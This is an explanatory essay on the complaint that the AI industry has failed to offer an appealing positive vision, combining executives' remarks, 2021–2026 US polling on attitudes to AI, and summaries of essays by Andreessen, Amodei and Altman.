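# Why the AI industry has struggled to offer an appealing future, and what that means for AI safety

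## What is the complaint about AI's missing positive vision, and who makes it?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta build AI systems that write, program and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Several of their leaders expect later systems to outperform people at nearly all intellectual work, and some have warned that such systems could cause mass unemployment or human extinction. In 2026, as Americans turned against the industry and its data centres, prominent figures in the industry began to say that it had never properly explained why anyone should want what it was building. Researchers and writers outside the companies had been making a related complaint for years. Some of the people who make this complaint think that a public without hope will not support AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from causing severe harm.

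### What the company leaders said

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the complaint most bluntly on David Senra's podcast on 23 August 2026. He said the field had not "done a very good job of explaining to people what the benefits are", or how to reduce the harms, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI*. He said people building AI had been announcing "a 25% chance we're going to destroy the world", then adding that they would race ahead anyway because otherwise the bad guys would get there first. Others, he said, had predicted that half of all jobs would disappear within a year and hoped that everyone would be okay.

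Altman objected both to the AI industry's tone and to what it had been offering. Some developers had proposed help for people who lost their jobs, such as a universal basic income (a regular payment to everybody, whether or not they work), but they had hardly discussed why people should end up with more power and freedom instead of less. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits* (2026) quotes his parody of the usual pitch: "dear peasants, we will bequeath upon you these gifts". Altman named no company, but many listeners took him to mean Anthropic, a rival whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly warned about job losses.

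Altman returned to the subject on Bloomberg Television on 3 September. He said the industry had done "a terrible job" and OpenAI a bad one, according to Bloomberg's story, which Deccan Chronicle ran as *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Fumbled at Communicating AI Benefits*. He said people "rightly get afraid" when they feel that AI leaders may not want them to have more power and autonomy. The same story reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 American data centre projects, together worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026, close to the total for all of 2025.

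Altman told Senra that some scepticism of rapid change is probably good for society, as Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman says AI industry has ‘not done a very good job’* (2026) reported. He also still issues warnings himself. On the day of the Bloomberg interview, he told the news site Axios that the next models would be "sobering for everybody". The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI* pointed out the contrast.

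Altman's replacement pitch is that AI helps people start businesses. In Axios' *Altman sees revenge of "idea guy"* (7 September 2026), he described a man who had used an OpenAI model to write software for a niche in one industry and sold it to 50 customers at about $500 a month. Altman said that hiring engineers would have cost millions, so until recently nobody would have written it. The interviewer was only half persuaded, saying that in Axios' own experience the tools transform life for "a very small percentage" of people, those who have ideas and are in a position to act on them.

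Other executives have said much the same. In a long, optimistic essay published in August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, called it surprising that talk from AI developers was "so filled with doom" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody's So Mad About AI*). In November, after midterm elections marked by conspicuous hostility to data centres, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt said, "Our industry does a terrible job of marketing our benefits" (quoted in TechRadar, *Google's former CEO thinks AI has a marketing problem*).

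Amodei's version of the complaint is older than any of these, and he assigns the blame differently. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he recalled that when he wrote *Machines of Loving Grace* in 2024, he thought it important to give people "something inspiring to fight for". He found it odd that both AI accelerationists, who hold that developers should build AI as fast as possible, and AI safety advocates seemed to have failed to do this. In the 2024 essay, he wrote that fear is one kind of motivator, "but it’s not enough: we need hope as ...". He wanted an outcome in which everyone is better off, so that people would have a reason to rise above their squabbles. He also rejected the label "doomer", a usually unfriendly word for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe, and explained that he dwelt on risks because they were all that stood between humanity and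 a fundamentally positive future.

Altman and Amodei agree that a positive vision of AI is missing, but they disagree about the role of warnings. Altman sees the talk of destruction as a large part of the problem. Amodei followed his hopeful essay with a long, deliberately unsettling one about the dangers, and presented the two as parts of one argument.

The executives' wording is also ambiguous. Saying that the industry has *explained* the benefits badly assumes that the benefits exist, that people would want them, and that people haven't heard about them. A missing *vision* is a worse problem, because better explaining can't help if there is nothing attractive to explain. Altman switches between the two complaints. Outside critics have mostly challenged the milder one, about explanation. The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI developers have fumbled at communicating the technology’s benefits*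 observes that "calling it a communications failure is itself a communications strategy". Schmidt's critic at TechRadar replied that millions of people have used ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, and can appreciate what these do for them while remaining unhappy about the rest. The technologist Anil Dash's *The Majority AI View* (2025) had already implied the opposite complaint, that people have heard too many grand visions. It reported that nearly every technical expert he talks to in the industry thinks companies have absurdly over-hyped a useful tool and forced it on everyone.

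An executive's admission of fault is hard to weigh as evidence. Altman included his own company in the criticism, which counts in his favour. But poor messaging is also one of the easiest faults for an industry to admit, because it can fix its messaging without changing what it builds.

### The complaint before 2026

In 2022, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, acted on a version of the complaint aimed at popular culture. Its *Envisioning positive futures with technology* describes media depictions of the future as "overwhelmingly dystopian". In response, the institute ran a worldbuilding contest that asked entrants for detailed roadmaps towards a future people would want. A screenwriting competition the same year invited pilot scripts set in a positive future.

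In July 2024 two bloggers, Rudolf Laine (who writes as L Rudolf L) and Florence, made the complaint about the AI world itself. In *Positive visions for AI*, L Rudolf L and Florence (2024) wrote that "as the promise of AI has drawn nearer", visions of its benefits "have paradoxically shrunk". To show how large the earlier ambitions were, they recalled that Alan Turing had predicted machines that would make humanity look feeble, and that the mathematician I. J. Good had called AI the last invention humanity would ever need to make. The AI safety movement grew out of a mailing list whose members discussed colonising the universe.

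Rudolf and Florence gave several reasons why the safety movement lacked a positive vision. People who think extinction is likely and near put their effort into avoiding it and have little left for describing what comes afterwards. People who work on policy keep quiet about the stranger benefits so as not to look weird. Rapid progress also drew researchers towards concrete engineering problems. Rudolf and Florence argued that the companies had lost their ambition too. DeepMind's founders had set out to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else, but Google's parent company had absorbed them, while OpenAI was increasingly occupied with profit and products. That left optimism to the accelerationists, who seemed to imagine little beyond valuable start-ups.

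This account comes from two participants, Rudolf and Florence, who did not try to measure whether visions had really shrunk. In the discussion under their post, a reader complained that their own attempt at a vision still shied away from radical possibilities such as uploading minds into computers. One of the two defended writing about the general forces that would shape the future, but conceded that they had avoided listing concrete outcomes largely "because it's hard".

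AI researchers had a separate reason for wanting a positive vision, which was to guide people who design systems and institutions, whatever it does for public morale. *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing*, published by Lehman and Ngo in the online AI magazine The Gradient in August 2024, argues that it may not be possible to rely on "mitigating harms" alone. For example, a school can protect its existing teaching by banning AI from students' essays, but its pupils will graduate into a world for which that teaching was not designed. Someone has to decide what education is for before anyone can say which uses of AI would improve it. The essay makes the same point about news, art and dating.

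Security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders brought the complaint to scientists in October 2025 with *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025). They cited a 2023 survey of 232 scientists in which concern about everyday use of generative AI outweighed excitement by nearly three to one. They share much of the gloom, and list AI-made misinformation, exploited data workers and concentrated corporate power among its causes. But they worry that people with the knowledge to steer AI will write it off as a lost cause and "sit out that process". The survey supports the claim that scientists are worried, but it doesn't address whether worried scientists withdraw, and some instead become critics or safety researchers.

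Other critics are more concerned with whose visions count than with a lack of visions. A few elites "draw on a very narrow set of fictions" when they imagine the future of AI, according to an article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute that invites the public to contribute alternatives. People within the small field of AI safety are also working towards different ends. *Four visions of Transformative AI success* sorts them into those who want AI systems as helpers, those who want autonomous AI systems, those who would enhance human brains, and those who would not build such AI at all. Positive visions therefore exist, but none has won wide agreement, even among specialists.

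### The terms of the argument

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In early September 2026 it covered GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had just begun to release. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI", which he defines as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone on tasks for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". When company leaders promise cures for most diseases or warn of catastrophe, they usually have something of this kind in mind rather than current chatbots, which may be one reason they and the public so often misunderstand each other.

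*Alignment* means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Rudolf and Florence distinguish it from control, which means stopping a system from doing what people do not want, whatever the system is trying to do. Both still involve unsolved technical problems. An *existential risk* is a risk that humans will go extinct or permanently lose control over the future. The heads of the leading AI companies have signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The grim talk Altman complains about was therefore, for a time, the industry's official position.

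Mass unemployment could be severe without being existential, and most people find it far easier to picture than extinction. Altman's complaint covers both harms, as does the phrase *pessimistic framing*, which here means presenting AI mainly through the harm it may do. But a message about jobs and a message about extinction may affect people differently.

*Safety measures* are the laws, company rules and technical work meant to stop advanced AI from causing severe harm. *Safety progress* means advance in any of three things:

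- safety research, such as finding methods of alignment that work;
- company practice, meaning what developers do without a legal duty, as when OpenAI kept Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities from ordinary users;
- binding rules, which apply to every developer, including those who doubt the danger.

Amodei makes the same distinction between company practice and binding rules. He considers voluntary steps an easy choice, but says laws can destroy economic value and coerce people who may turn out to be right. Public opinion probably matters most for laws, because legislators answer to voters, whereas a few hundred specialists can make progress in research without public attention.

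### Three claims in one complaint

People who say that AI lacks a positive vision, meaning a description of a future with advanced AI that is meant to be wanted and not only survived, tend to assert several things together:

1. The visions on offer are weak: vague, unbelievable or unattractive to the people who would have to live in them.
2. Safe development needs public optimism.
3. Pessimistic framing reduces support for safety measures.

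The claim that the visions are weak is about what the texts contain and how people respond to them. The other two claims are about cause and effect, so they need a different kind of evidence.

Each of these claims can be true without the others. The visions may be weak while safety progress continues, because frightened voters demand laws and engineers work on alignment out of worry or professional interest. Safe development may depend on hope, but warnings may not reduce that hope if people are losing it because they distrust the companies. And if dire warnings do reduce support for safety measures, calmer warnings might restore it without a positive vision of the future.

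That last combination is close to what Amodei believes. He says that at the height of public worry in 2023 and 2024, some of the least sensible people became prominent, used language that recalled religion or science fiction, and demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it. In his account, a backlash followed, the issue became polarised, and by 2025 and 2026 AI's opportunities, rather than its risks, were driving many political decisions. He concludes that people should discuss the risks soberly. But he presents this account as his impression, and other changes in those years could have moved politics in the same direction.

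Laine and Florence suspect that warnings about AI do another kind of harm, which could occur even if the warnings increased voters' support for safety laws. Warnings draw attention to the technology, and the two note that Altman has credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on the subject, with getting him interested in it. AI systems also learn from what people write about AI, so gloomy predictions might shape how they behave.

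Altman's remarks mainly concern the weakness of the visions. He says he worries about a backlash against AI, which is different from a loss of support for safety measures. A resident who helps block a data centre sets back OpenAI's building plans, but may well favour strict rules for frontier AI, and favour them more strongly after hearing that its makers see a one-in-four chance of disaster.

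## How does the public see AI, and what worries people?

More Americans view AI negatively than positively, and the gap has widened since 2021. The size of the measured gap depends heavily on the question. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys from 2026 that recruited people at random. It leaves out polls of volunteers who sign up online, because these can be badly wrong. In one such online poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% when Pew Research Center asked its randomly recruited panel the same question. Negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys, but where the pollster offered a middle answer, many people chose it and very few chose the positive one.

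### The trend since 2021

Pew has the longest of these series. It asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In the latest survey, of 3,488 adults on 22–28 June 2026, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited, and 37% felt both equally, with a margin of error of 1.8 points (Pew Research Center, *American Trends Panel Wave 195*, 2026). The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since (McClain and Park, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026).

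Nearly all of the rise therefore came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. Pew had used slightly different wording in 2021, but that can't explain the jump, because the December 2022 survey already used the new wording. OpenAI had released ChatGPT about two weeks before that survey. Over the next eight months, millions of people tried chatbots, and the heads of the leading AI companies signed their statement about extinction. Because the chatbots and the warnings reached the public in the same period, we can't tell from Pew's figures which caused the rise in concern. Even in 2021, concerned people outnumbered excited ones by two to one.

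The overall share of adults who are more concerned than excited about AI has been flat since 2023, but age groups have moved in opposite directions. Among adults under 30, the share fell slightly to 39% in 2024, then rose to 55% in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% in 2023 to 47%. Estimates for a single age group are less precise than those for the whole sample, but these changes are large.

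Gallup, which polls with Bentley University, found a different trend in *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). The share of adults who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in May 2026. Opinion again shifted most among adults under 30, with the share rising from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

Quinnipiac University's telephone polls show the sharpest recent change. In April 2025, 44% of adults thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. By March 2026 the figure was 55%, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 1,397 adults. The share expecting more good fell by only four points, to 34%, while the share with no opinion fell by seven, so much of the change may have come from people who previously had no opinion rather than from former optimists. In September the figures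 were almost the same, at 53% and 34%, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

NBC News asked a different question in a March 2026 poll and got similar results. *Poll* (Smith, 2026) reported that 57% of registered voters thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, while 34% thought the opposite. Of the subjects NBC asked about, only the Democratic Party and Iran were less popular than AI. The pollsters interviewed 1,000 voters by telephone and online between 27 February and 3 March, according to The Washington Times (2026). In October, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported that 57% of adults called AI bad for society and 42% called it good.

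| Pollster and date | What it asked | Negative | Middle | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | More concerned or more excited about AI in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup, May 2026 | More harm or more good | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | More harm or more good in day-to-day life | 55% | not offered | 34% |
| ABC News, October 2026 | Bad or good for society | 57% | not offered | 42% |

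Pew's total hardly moved between 2025 and 2026, while Gallup's and Quinnipiac's moved by 8 and 11 points, possibly because Pew asks about feelings and the other two ask about consequences. A person who was already uneasy can come to expect more harm without changing their answer to Pew.

### More use, less liking

Americans turned against AI while using it more. In Quinnipiac University polls, the share who said they had used AI to research topics rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026. Over the same period, the share who said they had used it to analyse data rose from 17% to 27%, and the share who volunteered that they had never used it fell from 33% to 27%. Gizmodo (2026) reported that the share of voters using tools such as ChatGPT rose from 48% in December 2025 to 56% in March in the NBC poll.

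This counts against the idea that people will like AI once they get to know it, but doesn't refute it, because none of these polls followed the same people over time, and the new users may be the happier ones. Quinnipiac's March poll suggests that people who say they know more about AI are both more hopeful and more worried. Among those who claimed to know a great deal, 40% expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives, and 50% were *very concerned* about it. Among those who said they knew hardly anything, the figures were 22% and 31%.

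People also judge AI's effect on themselves more favorably than its effect on society. In the October poll reported by ABC News, 50% of respondents said AI was good for them personally and 49% said it was bad, but a clear majority thought it was bad for society. TechRadar's writer described the same gap in reply to Eric Schmidt.

### What people fear

Jobs come up in almost every poll. McClain and Park found that 71% of adults expect AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, while only 5% expect more. When Gallup asked about the next ten years, 79% expected fewer jobs. Job loss was already among the main reasons people gave Pew for being concerned about AI in 2021, so the predictions of mass unemployment that Altman complains about did not create this fear, though they may well have strengthened it.

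People are much less likely to fear for their own jobs than to expect jobs in general to disappear. In March 2026, 30% of employed people told Quinnipiac they were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, found that 41% of workers were somewhat or very worried about losing their job *or* having their hours cut. Perhaps most of the worry about AI and jobs comes from the news rather than the workplace, or perhaps people are reluctant to imagine losing out themselves.

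The ABC poll asked people to rate several possible consequences of AI, and these shares called each one a "high risk":

- AI hacking into secure computer systems: 73%
- the elimination of many jobs: 65%
- people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI: 62%
- greater economic inequality: 54%
- human extinction: 33%

Privacy was not on that list, but it may belong near the top. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reported an April Fox News poll in which 63% of voters said AI hurts privacy and 13% said it helps. The same voters were negative about AI's effect on daily life by only five points.

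People also worry strongly about AI's effect on the young. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 64% thought AI would do more harm than good in education, up from 54% in 2025. They were more negative about its effect on education than on their own daily lives. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described Americans as united in their concern about AI's effect on the youngest generation. According to McClain and Park, most young adults expect AI to make human connection and creativity harder to come by. Most also use chatbots, and they are as likely to say that these hurt their own creativity as that they help it.

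In a March Quinnipiac poll, only 21% of respondents said they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time. Some 28% had shared a video and later found out that AI had made it, and 42% doubted they could tell a fake recording from a real one. In political advertisements, 38% wanted AI-made images and audio banned completely, and another 45% wanted them disclosed.

Electricity bills may shape opinion as much as anything on the list above, even though they have little to do with what AI systems can do. In the same poll, 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community and 24% supported one. Of the opponents, 72% gave electricity costs as part of their reason and 64% gave water use. This means almost half of all adults oppose a local data centre partly because of electricity costs. The question had no neutral answer, but Annenberg offered one, and 30% of people chose it,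 with 49% opposed and 21% in favour.

### How many people fear extinction?

Estimates of how many Americans fear extinction from AI range from about a quarter to about three-quarters. The highest comes from a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, in which 38% of people said they were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Roser takes this to mean that 73% of Americans believe there is a risk. That is a fair reading, but a person can be somewhat concerned about something they consider very unlikely. The poll also followed widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents.

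Roughly a quarter to a third of Americans consider extinction from AI a serious prospect, though many more feel uneasy about it. In the ABC poll, 33% said the risk was high. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reported that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was *likely* to make humanity extinct, in a survey taken for the magazine The Argument between 29 May and 3 June. Extinction ranked last on ABC's list, well behind hacking and jobs.

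People evidently want humans to stay in control of AI even if they don't expect it to cause extinction. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own.

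### What people hope for, and who is hopeful

People believe most readily in AI's benefits for medicine, but even there opinion is evenly split. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 43% expected AI to do more good than harm in health care and 45% expected the reverse. This was by far AI's best result among the three areas in the poll. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found a similar split on whether AI would improve patients' health. About three in ten adults thought AI could make health care easier to get, but about half thought it would damage relationships between patients and doctors. Sixty percent were uncomfortable with AI in diagnosis and treatment, while 30% were comfortable with it.

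People mostly object to letting a machine decide by itself. When Quinnipiac asked respondents to suppose that AI had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, 81% still wanted both an AI and a human to read theirs, and only 3% wanted the AI alone. Company leaders who promise cures are describing new drugs and discoveries. Someone may welcome those and still dread being treated by software, but a general question about "health care" combines the two.

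Most people have apparently heard about AI's benefits, contrary to what some executives think, but most also distrust the companies' motives. In a CBS News (2026) poll from May, 71% of adults said that one aim of AI companies was to make scientific and medical advances. But 78% said that the companies wanted to replace human workers, and 78% said that they wanted more power for themselves. The poll asked only about the companies' aims, so it doesn't show whether people expect the advances to happen.

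In September, 74% told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In March, only 5% thought that AI's development was being led by people or organisations that represented their interests, 47% thought it was being led by ones that did not, and 46% did not know enough to say.

Wealthier people are more hopeful about what AI will do for them. In households earning over $200,000 a year, 52% expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives, compared with 26% in those earning under $50,000. This gap lends some support to the Axios interviewer who doubted Altman's pitch. Men were also more hopeful than women, by 42% to 26%.

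Democrats and Republicans differ less on AI than on most American political questions, though the gap depends on how the question is worded. Roser gives Pew's figures as 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans more concerned than excited. In the ABC poll, 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans called AI bad for society. The gap was widest in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), where 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious.

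Americans are also more concerned about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries Pew compared with the United States, according to *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026). International comparisons are rough, since translation and national habits of answering surveys both affect the results. Still, if people in many countries are less worried about the same technology, the technology alone can't explain Americans' concern. The US job market, politics and public opinion of AI companies may all contribute.

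### Do worried people want rules?

People who worry about AI want it regulated, and so do many people who are not especially worried. In March 2026, 74% told Quinnipiac that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier. That included 88% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans. In September, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. In that poll, 34% of respondents expected more good than harm from AI. Even if everyone else supported the standards, at least 20 points of the 86% must have come from these optimists, which means that well over half of them supported the standards.

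Most people want AI to slow down, and fewer want it to stop. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% said that AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. When Quinnipiac offered four options in September, 47% chose slowing development, and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found a preference for slowing over stopping.

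Polls by campaign groups point the same way, but their choice of questions deserves more suspicion. A Future of Life Institute poll (2025) found that nearly three-quarters of adults favoured slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds favoured an immediate pause until developers prove their systems safe. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* describes a poll in which 1,007 likely voters had to choose between policies, and required safeguards beat both a ban and no rules. However, the safeguards option mentioned preventing AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control, goals few people would vote against.

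These answers don't show what people would give up for AI safety. Supporting safety standards in a poll requires no sacrifice, and people who already think AI is moving too fast would hardly mind if the standards slowed "AI development". A harder question would include a loss such as a delayed medical treatment, a higher price or a lead lost to China. The AP-NORC poll gives a slightly better sense of priorities because it asked about several goals. About half of adults considered it highly important for the government to promote innovation, and slightly fewer said the same of competing with China, which put both well behind human control. But respondents could call every goal important, so they didn't have to choose between them.

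People may also want AI regulated without making it a high priority. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, 77% of voters called it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Within days, The Argument's pollsters began asking voters for their two most important issues, and only 6% included AI. In that sample, 27% thought AI would probably cause human extinction, and nearly all of them (25% of the sample) left AI out of their top two.

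Jain's headline that these voters "don't care" is too harsh. Someone worried about prices and health care has no room left for AI in a list of two, and a voter who fears losing work to AI may well answer "jobs" or "the economy". The survey also predates September's warnings about rogue agents and most of the midterm campaign. But a politician with limited time will notice the 6% as well as the 86%.

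Voters who do care about AI have no obvious party to support. In October, ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) asked people which party they trusted to do a better job on each of 13 issues. On AI, 26% chose the Democrats, 19% the Republicans and 49% neither, the largest "neither" share for any issue, including corruption in government.

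## What futures have AI company leaders described?

Company leaders and investors have described their hopes for AI in public essays. The investor Marc Andreessen published an early and widely read one in October 2023, and Mark Zuckerberg published one of the longest in August 2026. The writers are most confident about medicine and wealth. They say much less about how people will earn a living once AI can do most jobs, although job loss comes up in almost every poll.

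### Andreessen's case for speed

Andreessen co-founded Netscape, an early web browser company, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" mainly argues that technology and free markets can solve most of the world's problems, according to VentureBeat. He expects an "intelligence takeoff" and calls AI "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone", in passages reprinted in Axios' *Shield your eyes*. He thinks the human population could "quite easily" reach 50 billion and later settle other planets, according to Jones (2023).

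In the future Andreessen describes, people still earn their living in markets, because human wants have no limit and there is always more work to do. He rejects a universal basic income, which he thinks would turn people into zoo animals kept by the state.

He sees delay as the danger, so he does not call for safety problems to be solved first. He argues that AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, so slowing it down would mean more deaths. He calls deaths that AI would have prevented, had it been built, "a form of murder". He lists "trust and safety" and "existential risk" among his enemies, which he says are ideas and not people.

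This argument includes the deaths that delay would cause but omits any caused by haste. About 60 million people die each year. Even if AI could prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, since 1% of the roughly 8 billion people alive is 80 million. Andreessen would presumably reply that the risk is far smaller, or that delay would not reduce it. He may be right, but that is a dispute about probabilities, which the word "murder" doesn't help settle.

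Meyer (2023) argued that Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" is both political and utopian, despite Andreessen's denials. A Pixel Envy blog post, *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto'*, accepted that progress is good but found a "dark, deeply pessimistic worldview" in the manifesto's details. Andreessen blocked the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on Twitter after Patel published counterarguments. Andreessen's firm still presents the manifesto as a challenge to a "prevailing pessimistic narrative" about technology (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2026).

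### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) is nearly three times as long as the manifesto. It is also much easier to check, because Amodei shows how he reached his estimates.

Amodei assumes that "powerful AI" exists and that people have made it safe, then asks what it could achieve in five to ten years. He uses the term for millions of fast copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner. Each copy can do whatever a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials, directing experiments and operating laboratory equipment.

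His answer depends on what he calls the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much a task speeds up when more intelligence is available. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from extra pilots. In the same way, more intelligence achieves little when something else is scarce. He lists five things that can hold it back:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another.
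- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead, however clever they are.
- **People.** Laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials all take time to change.
- **The laws of physics.**

Over time, Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these limits, for example by inventing laboratory methods that replace slow animal experiments.

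He then applies this to biology. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He thinks these discoveries depend mainly on talent, because the same few people often make several of them, and because many could have come much earlier. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria for about 25 years before anyone turned it into a general tool. Many of the discoveries also don't depend on each other, so a large number of AI systems could pursue them at the same time.

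Amodei therefore guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He calls this the "compressed 21st century". He doubts that a century of progress could fit into a single year, since experiments would still take time and some would still have to wait for others. His predictions for the period include:

- prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases;
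- a fall of 95% or more in both cancer cases and cancer deaths;
- prevention of Alzheimer's disease and most genetic disease;
- cures for most mental illness;
- a doubling of the human lifespan, to about 150 years.

Amodei acknowledges that the tenfold figure is a guess, but he gives reasons for it that are specific enough for a biologist to dispute. His case for the longer lifespan is weaker. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 during the 20th century, and he suggests that another doubling would continue the trend. But he concedes that the earlier gain came mostly from preventing deaths in childhood, which is little evidence that anyone can slow ageing. His better evidence is that some drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50%.

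Amodei is less confident about poverty, because economies depend on human decisions and institutions. His "dream scenario" is 20% annual economic growth in developing countries, half from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. He says this would lift sub-Saharan Africa from about $2,000 per person to China's current level in five to ten years. But even if the population doesn't grow, 20% annual growth would turn $2,000 into only about $5,000 after five years and about $12,400, close to China's level, after ten. The East Asian economies he cites as a precedent grew at about 10% a year.

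On peace and government, he sees "no strong reason" to think that AI naturally favours democracy, since it also improves propaganda and surveillance. He wants a coalition of democracies to get ahead in AI, deny its adversaries key resources such as chips, and share the benefits with countries that support it. This plan conflicts with his concern for safety, because a coalition that has to scale up quickly to stay ahead has less time to fix dangerous systems.

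Amodei finds work and meaning the hardest of his five areas, because whole societies settle such questions gradually and nobody can work them out in advance. He worries less about meaning than about income, because people already enjoy swimming and video games without being the best at them, and he thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships. He expects people to keep their jobs for a while, because if AI does 90% of a job, the person doing the other 10% becomes much more productive, and that part can grow into new work. Eventually, though, AI may become so cheap and capable that this stops being true. He suggests that a universal basic income might be a small part of the solution, and imagines AI systems running the economy and passing resources to people. He admits that nobody has described a good arrangement yet.

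One objection to the essay is that its predictions are too modest. Amodei grants that AI will probably help to build better AI, yet he describes a decade in which it remains roughly as clever as a team of geniuses. A much more capable system might get around limits that he treats as fixed, perhaps with robots that run experiments day and night. He anticipates this objection in his footnotes, where he says that extra intelligence will bring diminishing returns and that society can absorb only so much change at once. The point about society is a good reason to want slower change, but it doesn't show that change will be slow.

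### Altman's abundance

Sam Altman's most specific plan for sharing the gains from AI is in *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), the oldest text discussed here. He warned that most people would end up worse off unless public policy changed. He proposed taxing companies and land, which he expected to hold most of the value in an AI economy, and distributing some of the wealth.

Altman's *The Intelligence Age* (2024) is vaguer. It says superintelligence may arrive in "a few thousand days". The Decoder's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman predicts "Intelligence Age"* lists the nearer benefits as personal assistants, customised education and help with health care. Fortune (2024) reports that the later ones are "astounding triumphs" such as fixing the climate and founding a space colony. Altman writes that the future will be so bright that "no one can do it justice" by describing it now. Axios' *Altman's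 hazy AI utopia* (2024) replied that people live and work in the "now", and that AI still made things up and was expensive to run.

Altman's *The Gentle Singularity*, which followed in June 2025, predicts that intelligence and energy will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. Robots will build more robots, and the cost of intelligence will fall towards the cost of electricity. People will still love their families and swim in lakes. "Whole classes of jobs" will disappear, but Altman expects people to find new things to do, as they did after the industrial revolution, partly because they care about other people in a way that they don't care about machines. He says developers should first solve alignment and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available.

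Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objected to Altman's reassuring tone. His *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* argues that Altman is trying to convince readers that everything will be fine, when "very clearly the default is for everything to be not fine". Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) describes Altman's central thesis as "AI is all upside". That is unfair, since Altman mentions the lost jobs and says that some things "will go really wrong". A better criticism is that he doesn't explain how people will live between losing their old work and finding new work. He had proposed specific taxes in 2021, but in 2025 he said only that a richer world could "seriously entertain new policy ideas".

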